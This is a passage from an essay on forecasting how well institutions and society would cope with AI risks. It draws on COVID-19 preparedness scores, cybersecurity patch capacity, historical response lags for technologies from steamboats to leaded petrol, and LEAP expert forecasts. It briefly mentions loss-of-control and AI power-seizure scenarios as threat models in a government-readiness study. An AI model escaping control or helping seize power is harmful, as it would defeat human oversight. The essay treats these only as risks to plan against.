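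The two papers share an author who works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped produce the index. The 2024 paper also mainly used the index's 2021 edition, which came out after the pandemic began, so its main results aren't a strict test of prediction.

Other researchers adjusted for the same problems and found no benefit from preparedness. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and allowed for under-reporting, age, income, altitude, season and several other factors. None of the 12 preparedness measures it tested had a meaningful relationship with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Higher trust, both between people and in government, was associated with fewer infections. If that relationship is causal, raising trust between people to Denmark's level in every country might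 have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented about 13%.

Bollyky's and Ledesma's teams used estimates of infections and deaths from the same institute, so the difference in their results probably comes from the factors they adjusted for and the periods they studied. For countries with incomplete death records, both teams also relied on that institute's statistical models. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, mostly avoided this problem by studying 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths from all causes. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship weakened when the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically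 significant in either group. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, but the result also suggests that the index partly measured wealth and strong institutions.

Whether the index appears to predict pandemic deaths also depends on when it is tested. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates.

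Even with the favourable correlation of −0.55, preparedness scores accounted for only about 30% of the variation in death rates. A forecaster using that figure would expect a country one standard deviation above average in preparedness to do about half a standard deviation better than average on deaths, while one using the results from Bollyky and colleagues would expect almost no difference. A high national score is therefore a reason to raise a forecast of how well a country will cope, but only slightly, and how it performed in a realistic exercise or a recent emergency is better evidence.

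### Software flaws and the capacity to fix them

Emergencies on the scale of COVID-19 are rare, but criminals attack software every day. Forecasters can therefore check much more often how well defenders are coping, though they still need to choose their measure carefully.

Suppose that people record 50,000 software flaws in one year and 100,000 the next, and that attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 700 to 1,400, even though the percentage stays the same. Security staff have to deal with every exploited flaw that affects their systems, and they don't know in advance which flaws those will be. The Australian data that Gandhi and colleagues collected include a 31% rise in publicly reported flaws in 2023. If the exploited share had stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws would also have risen by 31%.

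A rise in recorded flaws can also mean that software is becoming safer, if AI finds existing flaws and developers repair them before criminals notice. This depends on how fast developers can make repairs. Suppose a team can fix 1,000 flaws a month and usually receives 800 reports. If AI tools increase the number of reports to 2,000 a month, the team will have 12,000 unfixed flaws after a year, even though it now fixes 1,000 a month instead of 800.

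A repair also protects only those who install it. If developers fix half of the reported flaws and 60% of hospitals install each fix, the average hospital is protected against 30% of the flaws. This is why Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly people install updates. A count of the flaws AI has found is better evidence of AI's capabilities than of society's ability to cope.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest letting defenders use the most capable AI systems before similar ones become widely available. This helps only if defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the updates before attackers gain access to similar systems. If criminals get such systems after six months, a hospital that takes three months to install a fix gains some protection, but one that takes a year gains very little.

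Financial losses show the combined effect of attacks and defences. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median LEAP expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Experts who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers, and that old computer systems and human behaviour remain easy to exploit.

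Yet these forecasts are lower than the recent trend. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The median expert expected growth of only 22% a year, even if AI progressed rapidly. Either the experts expected defences to improve, or they thought the recent growth couldn't last for other reasons. The figures also depend on how many victims report their losses. Many respondents expected much of the increase to come from deception, such as fake videos and personalised messages, which fixing software does little to prevent.

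### Turning the evidence into probabilities

A forecaster can now answer the earlier question of whether at least 80% of the US hospitals that lose access to patient records in a cyberattack during 2031 will restore it within three days. The figures below are invented, and each row adjusts the estimate in the row above.

| Evidence | Estimate if AI progress is slow | Estimate if AI progress is rapid |
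|---|---|---|
| 60% of attacked hospitals recovered in time last year, and the share is rising slowly | 30% | 30% |
| More hospitals may need the same few repair specialists at once | 28% | 15% |
| AI tools may help staff to rebuild their systems | 30% | 22% |
| The country has a high general preparedness score | 32% | 24% |

The estimate starts with what hospitals have achieved, since that is the most direct evidence. The general preparedness score comes last and changes the result by only two points. The final row gives the probability of strong coping in each scenario, which the formula for total risk requires. Someone who disagrees with the 24% can say which row they would change.

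### Whether governments could act, and would

Although hospitals can prepare for an attack, only a government can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to assess governments' capabilities without first predicting which crisis will happen. It describes each government power as an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. Assessors then ask, across varied crisis scenarios, whether each power would be relevant, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

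This approach is meant to avoid preparing for the wrong emergency. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The approach still requires some forecasting, because judging whether a government could use a power in time is itself a forecast of society's ability to cope.

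In a small trial, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 powers on their list. They judged that governments could use some of their existing capacity against cyberattacks and biological attacks, but were less ready for loss of control or for a small group using AI to seize power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 powers, with no substitutes. If each power had a 90% chance of being ready, and these chances were independent, a government would have a 28% chance of having all 12 ready. A well-run government would probably be ready in several areas at once, so the true figure could be higher. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each power, and they don't put much weight on the results.

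A government that can act may still choose not to. LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. If each date means the end of the year, and no such restriction has happened yet, these forecasts imply a chance of about 11% a year until 2028, 18% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 16% a year from 2031 to 2034.

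Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They also expected the European Union to gain the necessary powers in August 2026, under Article 93 of its AI Act. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary caution by companies would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

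The US order of June 2026 on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 didn't meet the definition because Anthropic had already released both models. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch for government action on GPT-5.6 and related models that might meet it.

The rule makes the question easy to settle, but it leaves out much of what matters for coping. It would count a government that delayed a harmless model for a week but not one that withdrew a dangerous model an hour after its release. A restriction could also reflect either alert regulators or unusually dangerous AI. A more useful question would be how likely a government is to restrict a model within 30 days if independent tests show that the model can disable hospital networks.

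Experts don't seem to think that governments will wait for a disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. That implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035, compared with a 75% chance that a government restricts a release by 2034. If both figures are right, there is at least a 44% chance of a restriction without such an event happening first.

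AI could also change the governments people rely on. Without assuming any pace of AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies in that group would become authoritarian, partly because AI makes surveillance and censorship easier. Even an accurate estimate of how well today's governments would cope may therefore be too optimistic for a future with rapid progress.

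## How institutions responded to earlier technologies

Optimists about AI often point out that societies have learned to live with dangerous technologies before, but pessimists can name just as many warnings that governments ignored for decades. Forecasters who use this history to predict how well society will cope with AI have to turn it into a base rate, meaning how often or how quickly something happened across a whole set of similar cases.

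The forecaster should settle which cases belong in the set before looking at how they ended. Otherwise someone who already believes that society copes will think of the ozone layer, and someone who doesn't will think of asbestos. One workable rule is to include a case if experts or official records showed that a spreading technology could seriously harm people, and if at least 25 years have passed since then. For each case, the forecaster records:

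1. when someone first documented the hazard
2. when the first binding rule came
3. when the harm measurably fell
4. how fast the technology was changing or spreading.

The response lag is the time between the first good evidence of a hazard and the first measure shown to reduce the harm. It can be much longer than the time to the first rule, because some rules have no effect.

The six cases below fit the rule and are well documented. Many other cases fit it too, so these six give only a rough starting figure.

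### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on June 9, 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The next year, a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice, and Congress required similar measures 35 years later.

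Ignorance caused part of the delay. Some people believed that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s with federally funded experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry, but few people on the rivers read its report. Many politicians also thought the government should not regulate boat safety, until disasters changed their minds. The House passed the first federal safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That law gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection.

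Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested the effect of federal steamboat safety laws using records of explosions and traffic on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They found no effect from the 1838 law. A second law in 1852 introduced yearly pressure tests and licences for engineers. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate per mile travelled averaged about 63% below what the earlier trend predicted.

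Langlois and colleagues dispute historians' description of steamboats before 1852 as a case of failed self-regulation. The explosion rate per mile of travel had already fallen by about 80% between the late 1820s and the five years before the second law. One reason was a new pump that kept boilers full of water while boats waited at the dock. But traffic was doubling about every six years, so the number of explosions still grew. The data imply about four explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1850, then five in 1853, after the law passed.

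### Motor-car deaths

Cars show the same pattern on a larger scale. These figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026):

| Year | Miles driven in the US (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
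| 2024 | 3,294 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Between 1909 and 1966, the death rate per mile of driving fell by 88%, but people drove so much more that yearly deaths rose 43-fold. Whether society was coping depends on whether one looks at deaths per mile or deaths per year.

Connecticut set a speed limit in 1901, but the federal government didn't regulate the design of cars until 1966. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) explains that earlier safety campaigns had concentrated on roads and drivers. When Ford advertised a car's safety features in 1956, the model sold badly, and the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. In 1959, Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Ralph Nader argued in magazine articles that manufacturers already knew how to build safer cars.

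Once politicians paid attention, they moved quickly. Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. General Motors had hired private detectives to find material to discredit him, and when this became public, its president had to apologise at a televised Senate hearing. Congress passed the new safety law without a recorded vote against it, and President Johnson signed it ten months after the book came out.

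Researchers still disagree about how much the law achieved. The death rate fell by about 3.6% a year from 1909 to 1966 and by 2.6% a year afterwards, which seems to suggest that the law had little effect. But the rate had been rising in the five years before the law, then fell for ten years in a row. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drove safer cars less carefully, cancelling out the benefit. The US road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Progress can also reverse, since both deaths and the death rate were higher in 2024 than in 2014.

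### Leaded petrol

Manufacturers began adding a lead compound to petrol in the early 1920s to make engines run smoothly. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* describes a cluster of poisonings among workers who handled the compound at a New Jersey refinery. Of those affected, 80% had convulsions and five died. In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens." The government held a hearing that May, and sales resumed after a brief pause. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018), Henderson's prediction about use had come true by 1950.

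Institutions were slow to respond to the dangers of lead for several reasons. Before the 1940s, scientists couldn't measure small enough amounts of lead to study its effects on the public. The lead industry paid for most of the health research and could stop scientists from publishing it. Until 1970, no federal agency had clear authority to protect people from environmental hazards.

*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came to regulate lead emissions from cars. Bridbord and Hanson had both recently left university when the EPA gave them the job of writing the rule, mainly because nobody else was available. A lobbyist for a lead company offered Hanson a much better-paid job. Industry witnesses said that as many as 50 refineries might close, but only one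 small refinery did, purportedly because of the rules. After an environmental group sued, a court gave the EPA 30 days to decide, and in December 1973 the agency issued a rule that aimed to cut lead emissions from cars by 60% to 65% by 1980.

The health rule's effect is hard to judge because new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway. From 1975, most had catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters. Mielke treats the converters as the main reason lead began to disappear. Bridbord and Hanson reply that the health rule also covered older cars and gave other countries a reason to act.

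The benefits are clearer. In the late 1970s, nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. By 1999–2002, that share had fallen by 98%. Harm can fall quickly once a government acts. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that 57.8% of children tested in Shanghai were above the same level in 1997, when the city began to phase out leaded petrol, and 25.7% a year later. But Shanghai began its phase-out more than 70 years after Henderson's warning, and 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021). Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

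### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed serious damage. Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) identifies human-made chemicals as its primary cause. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of these chemicals.

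Several things made it easier for governments to agree on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting ozone-depleting chemicals. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits because it expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Governments also didn't have to settle everything at once. The original treaty required only a 50% cut in CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

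The atmosphere has responded much more slowly than governments did. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, dates the peak of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica to around 2000. They have since fallen by about a third, relative to levels before the hole appeared. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2022 scientific assessment expected Antarctic ozone to recover by about 2066, almost 80 years after the treaty.

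Recovery may come later than that date. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that actual emissions differ sharply from that assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with debris from space, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

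### The spread of nuclear weapons

In June 1945, before the first nuclear test, scientists working on the American bomb warned the government in the Franck Report that secrecy wouldn't preserve an American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970.

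The treaty took 25 years largely because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, and because several countries wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. It became possible once both superpowers saw the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat to themselves. It also helped that making enriched uranium or plutonium takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and satellites have some chance of finding.

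Six countries had built nuclear weapons by 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. One was Israel, which has never officially confirmed having them. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them since, so the rate fell from 2.4 new nuclear states per decade to about 0.7. Scholars disagree about how much of the decline the treaty caused, because countries that didn't want nuclear weapons were also the most willing to sign. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan may have mattered more. The treaty didn't stop Iraq, a member, from running a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s.

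### The Year 2000 computer fault

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning about this in 1971. Few organisations acted until after the consultant Peter de Jager described the problem in *Computerworld* in 1993. In February 1998, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to make sure that the fault didn't disrupt any critical programme. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on repairs.

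The long delay in fixing the millennium bug made some sense, since programmers in the 1970s expected someone to replace their software before 2000. The later response was fast because everyone knew the exact deadline and engineers knew how to fix the fault. A company that did nothing would also suffer most of the consequences itself, unlike the companies that put lead in petrol.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people still argue about why. Those who defend the effort to fix the Y2K bug point to faults that engineers found during testing, and to some that they missed. One missed fault made a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the effort was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had prepared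 little also had few serious failures. But those countries and businesses often relied less on computers, and they could use software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

Both arguments have some force. Testing power stations, banks and hospitals in advance was probably worthwhile, because even a short failure there could have done serious harm. Many other organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Forecasters have trouble learning from the quiet New Year because it fits both a serious hazard that was handled well and a hazard that was never very serious. Forecaster B's low estimate of risk under fast progress is ambiguous in the same way, since it could reflect faith in institutions or a belief that AI is easy to control.

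### The response lags compared

The last column of this table starts the clock later, when the evidence became much harder to dismiss.

| Case | Hazard first documented | Binding rules | Harm clearly fell | Response lag | Lag from stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1816 | 1838; first effective law in 1852 | 1853 | 36 years | 16 years, from the Franklin Institute's 1836 report |
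| Motor cars (US) | 1900 | 1901 for speed; 1966 for vehicle design | After 1909 per mile; after 1972 in total | 66 years | 7 years, from the 1959 articles |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1925 | 1973 | Late 1970s | 48 years | 8 years, from Clair Patterson's 1965 study of lead pollution |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978 for US spray cans; 1987 for the treaty | After about 2000 | 13 years | 2 years, from the discovery of the hole |
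| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1970 | After 1970, if the treaty worked | 25 years | 25 years, as the evidence was strong from the start |
| Year 2000 fault | 1971 | 1998 | January 2000, if the danger was real | 27 years | 5 years, from the 1993 article |

In these six cases, institutions took a median of about 32 years to respond after the first evidence, but about eight years after the stronger evidence. Optimists and pessimists can therefore both cite the cases accurately, depending on which evidence they count from.

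A forecaster can turn the lags into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record so that a small sample never gives 0% or 100%. None of the six hazards received an effective response within ten years of the first evidence, so the rule gives a probability of one in eight, or about 13%. Four of the six received one within ten years of the stronger evidence, which gives five in eight, or about 63%.

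The 63% is probably too high. The later dates are easy to identify now partly because action followed them. People remember the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole as a turning point, but similar evidence that changed nothing doesn't stand out. A forecaster who starts from the higher figure should be able to name the evidence about a particular AI hazard that officials and companies can no longer dismiss, and say whether anyone could have recognised it as decisive at the time.

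### Two forecasts that failed

The table shows how fast institutions acted, but not whether people at the time could have predicted it. At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting India, which had conducted a test in 1974. Today there are nine, not counting South Africa, which dismantled its weapons around 1990.

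Kennedy's forecast was roughly right about capability but wrong about how many countries would choose to build a bomb. The 1996 treaty to ban nuclear tests listed 44 countries with nuclear reactors, and several that have never built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, could have done so. Some countries never much wanted nuclear weapons. Others, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their programmes under American pressure, which is an example of successful coping.

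It would be unfair to count Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons as a simple error, because he added the condition "unless we are successful", and governments did then negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A proper test would require seeing what happens without a treaty. The closest evidence comes from India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined and all built nuclear weapons. Of the roughly 185 countries that joined as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has built them. This pattern fits Kennedy's warning, but it would also appear if countries that wanted weapons refused to sign.

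The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. World cereal production has grown from about 0.9 billion tonnes a year in 1961 to about 3 billion, while the population has grown from about 3 billion to 8 billion, so the harvest per person has risen by roughly a third.

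In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich correctly predicted that the population would grow quickly. His main mistake was to underestimate how quickly farmers would adopt new seeds and how well governments would support them. The main technology that fed the growing population, high-yielding wheat and rice, already existed when the book came out, so he didn't need to foresee new inventions. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, guaranteed farmers a price for their crop and helped them buy fertiliser. Its wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

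A larger harvest doesn't guarantee that people can eat. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh's 1974 famine came in a year when the country had more food per person than in the years around it. Floods had left many labourers without work, and they couldn't afford rice. Someone who correctly forecast farming technology would have missed that famine unless they had also forecast how institutions would treat the poor.

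Kennedy and Ehrlich both expected too little from institutions, but famous failed warnings are a biased sample. Henderson was also pessimistic about society's ability to cope when he warned about leaded petrol in 1925, and he was right.

### What carries over to AI

Bernardi and colleagues begin their case for adaptation by observing that societies typically adapt to new technologies over time, as the United Kingdom did to road accidents and smoking. There are several reasons to be careful about extending this to AI.

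The table can include a response lag only after the response has come. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and 46 years later global emissions had still not clearly fallen. Adding climate change as a lag of at least 46 years raises the table's median from 32 years to 36. Leaving out such unfinished cases makes institutions look faster than they are. The worst possible cases are also missing, because they might leave nobody to compile a table. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, could have led to a full nuclear war.

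The record can also omit hazards that turned out to be imaginary, which would bias it the other way. For the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and judged that only four were real false alarms. This suggests that omitting false alarms distorts the record less than many sceptics assume, at least for pollution and public health.

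A society can eventually adapt to a technology but suffer harm in the meantime that few people would have accepted in advance. About 1.5 million Americans died on the roads from 1900 to 1966. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points because of leaded petrol. An optimist who relies on these cases should say whether they expect society's response to work eventually and how much harm they expect before it does.

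Steamboat traffic doubled roughly six times during the 36 years it took to get an effective law, and the miles Americans drove doubled about 13 times between 1900 and 1966. In METR's recent measurements, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, six doublings take two years and 13 take a little over four. The comparison is rough because task length measures capability, while traffic and miles driven measure use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, institutions have more time than these figures suggest.

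Controlling a hazard at its source is easier when few people can produce it, as with CFCs and enriched uranium. With AI, the number of producers is growing. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. The most advanced models still require far more money, so governments may be able to supervise the few companies that build them, but only until others can build similar models.

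The number of actors matters less when each suffers from its own mistakes. Millions of organisations had to deal with the Year 2000 bug, and most did so without waiting for a law. A bank has a similar reason to protect itself against AI-assisted hackers. A company whose model helps those hackers bears much less of the damage, unless courts or regulators make it pay.

Institutions' record of eventually fixing a technology's problems provides little comfort when a mistake is permanent. Replacing a bad boiler solves the problem, but lead from old cars is still in city soil. AI has examples of both. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have already copied. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. For a permanent mistake, the relevant question is how likely institutions are to act before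 it happens.

### Do modern institutions respond faster?

The strongest evidence that institutions now respond faster is in the table. Among the five hazards first documented in 1900 or later, the lags generally get shorter, from 66 years for cars to 13 for ozone. There are also good reasons to expect this. In 1925 no federal agency had a clear duty to act on Henderson's warning, but the EPA issued its lead rule three years after it was created. Governments now have permanent safety agencies, scientists monitor the atmosphere from satellites, and news of an accident reaches officials within minutes. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, before AI had caused anything comparable to the *Moselle* disaster.

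Missing cases explain some of the apparent improvement. A hazard first documented in 1974 can be in the table today only if its lag was 52 years or less, so a recent case with a lag as long as that for motor cars couldn't appear yet. Early rules also aren't always effective. Someone assessing the response to steamboats in 1840 would have found a new federal safety law and concluded that the problem was under control. Modern agencies can still perform badly, as the mixed record of COVID-19 preparedness scores suggests.

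A forecaster could reasonably expect a shorter lag for AI than the 32-year median, perhaps closer to the 13 years for ozone, but even that may be too slow. If AI becomes capable of a serious new kind of harm by 2030, and good evidence of the hazard first appeared in 2023, a 13-year lag would delay an effective response until 2036. To be ready by 2030, institutions would have to respond within seven years, about twice as fast as they did to CFCs.

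### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave a more general reason for late responses in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around it, and change has become slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, when Americans owned 8,000 cars, a government could have required almost any design, but few people could have foreseen 50,000 deaths a year.

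Leaded petrol fits this pattern less well. Henderson described the hazard in 1925, before most drivers used the fuel and while manufacturers could still have chosen a different additive. The main obstacle was that the burden of proof fell on critics rather than the industry. Molina and Rowland also warned about CFCs before anyone had seen an ozone hole, and the United States acted on part of their warning within four years. Hazards can therefore be recognized early, but this helps only if someone has the power and motive to act.

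Forecasting AI capabilities can weaken Collingridge's dilemma by giving institutions some knowledge of a technology's effects earlier. Tests might show, for example, that a model can disable a hospital's network before criminals have access to anything similar. But capability tests can't reveal effects that depend on how millions of people will use a system, such as a gradual loss of skills or trust. For those effects, the dilemma remains close to what Collingridge described.

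Collingridge advised people to stop relying on accurate predictions and to choose technologies they can easily correct after finding a mistake. A hospital that adopts an AI system to plan treatment could keep enough trained staff to work without it. If the hospital dismisses those staff, it might learn within a month that the system is dangerous but still need years to replace the system. A forecast of society's ability to cope should therefore include how long it will take to discover that a system should be switched off and how hard it will be to do so.

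## What risk estimates become when conditions are fixed

If institutions take years to respond to a new hazard, the risk from AI should depend heavily on how fast the technology advances. LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 asked forecasters separately about the slow scenario for 2030, in which AI only assists human workers, and the rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best of them. The question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these answers from the median expert:

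| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. The ratio may shrink for the later dates because the scenarios describe only what AI can do in 2030. Someone who assumes slow progress until then can still expect AI to surpass people in 2040, so the 2% covers some futures with extremely capable AI.

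Dividing each increase by the number of years it covers gives a rough annual risk. Under rapid progress, it is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% from 2050 to 2100. Under slow progress, it is about 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.02% afterwards. The annual risk may fall because the experts expect people who get through the first decades of advanced AI to become better at managing it, or the experts may just have chosen round numbers.

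AI also makes up more of the total risk if progress is rapid. In that scenario, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, and AI's share at about two thirds. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, which implies a total risk of around 7%. On these figures, other causes add about 5 percentage points in both scenarios, so the experts apparently don't expect rapid progress to do much to prevent other catastrophes.

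These shares depend on what counts as AI-related. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics and still give different figures for AI risk.

### Warnings and lost time

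Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The median expert thought a smaller disaster was likely, giving a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Almost any global catastrophe would also meet this lower threshold. If the experts' overall risk of global catastrophe by 2050 lies between the 1% they gave for slow progress and the 5% they gave for rapid progress, then only about 2% to 8% of the futures with an AI disaster above the lower threshold also include a global catastrophe.

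That doesn't show that the experts trust governments to learn from disasters. An accident that kills 50 people is unlikely to lead to 800 million deaths whatever anyone does afterwards. Even if governments do learn from a smaller disaster, the lessons may apply to a different hazard. Forecasters most often expected the smaller disasters to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A power cut caused by faulty AI might lead to stricter rules for electricity companies without making an engineered pandemic any less likely.

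Warnings may also come too late. The experts thought that if a major AI disaster happens by 2050, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050, this implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The chance would presumably be higher under rapid progress, but AI could still surpass the best people before a disaster persuades governments to act.

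### Cybercrime under slow and rapid progress

The median expert's forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI differ much less between the two scenarios:

| Year | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

One reason is that these totals include crimes that would happen without AI, while the catastrophe question left out disasters unrelated to AI. Losses rise from the nearly $21 billion that victims reported in 2025 by about $25 billion under slow progress and by roughly twice as much, $49 billion, under rapid progress. The experts were also very unsure. Under rapid progress, they saw a one in four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more in 2031.

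The two forecasts of crime in 2026 already differ by 24%, even though what AI can do in 2030 can't affect crime four years earlier. Respondents presumably took the scenario of extremely capable AI by 2030 as evidence that AI is already advancing quickly. The 52% gap in 2031 therefore isn't a pure estimate of the damage that extra capability would cause.

### What the LEAP figures still combine

Each of LEAP's conditional forecasts averages over good and bad responses by society. The scenarios specified how capable AI would be, but not whether governments would inspect it or hospitals would be ready for attacks. The rise from 2% to 10% by 2100 could therefore come from society coping less well, the technology being more dangerous, or both.

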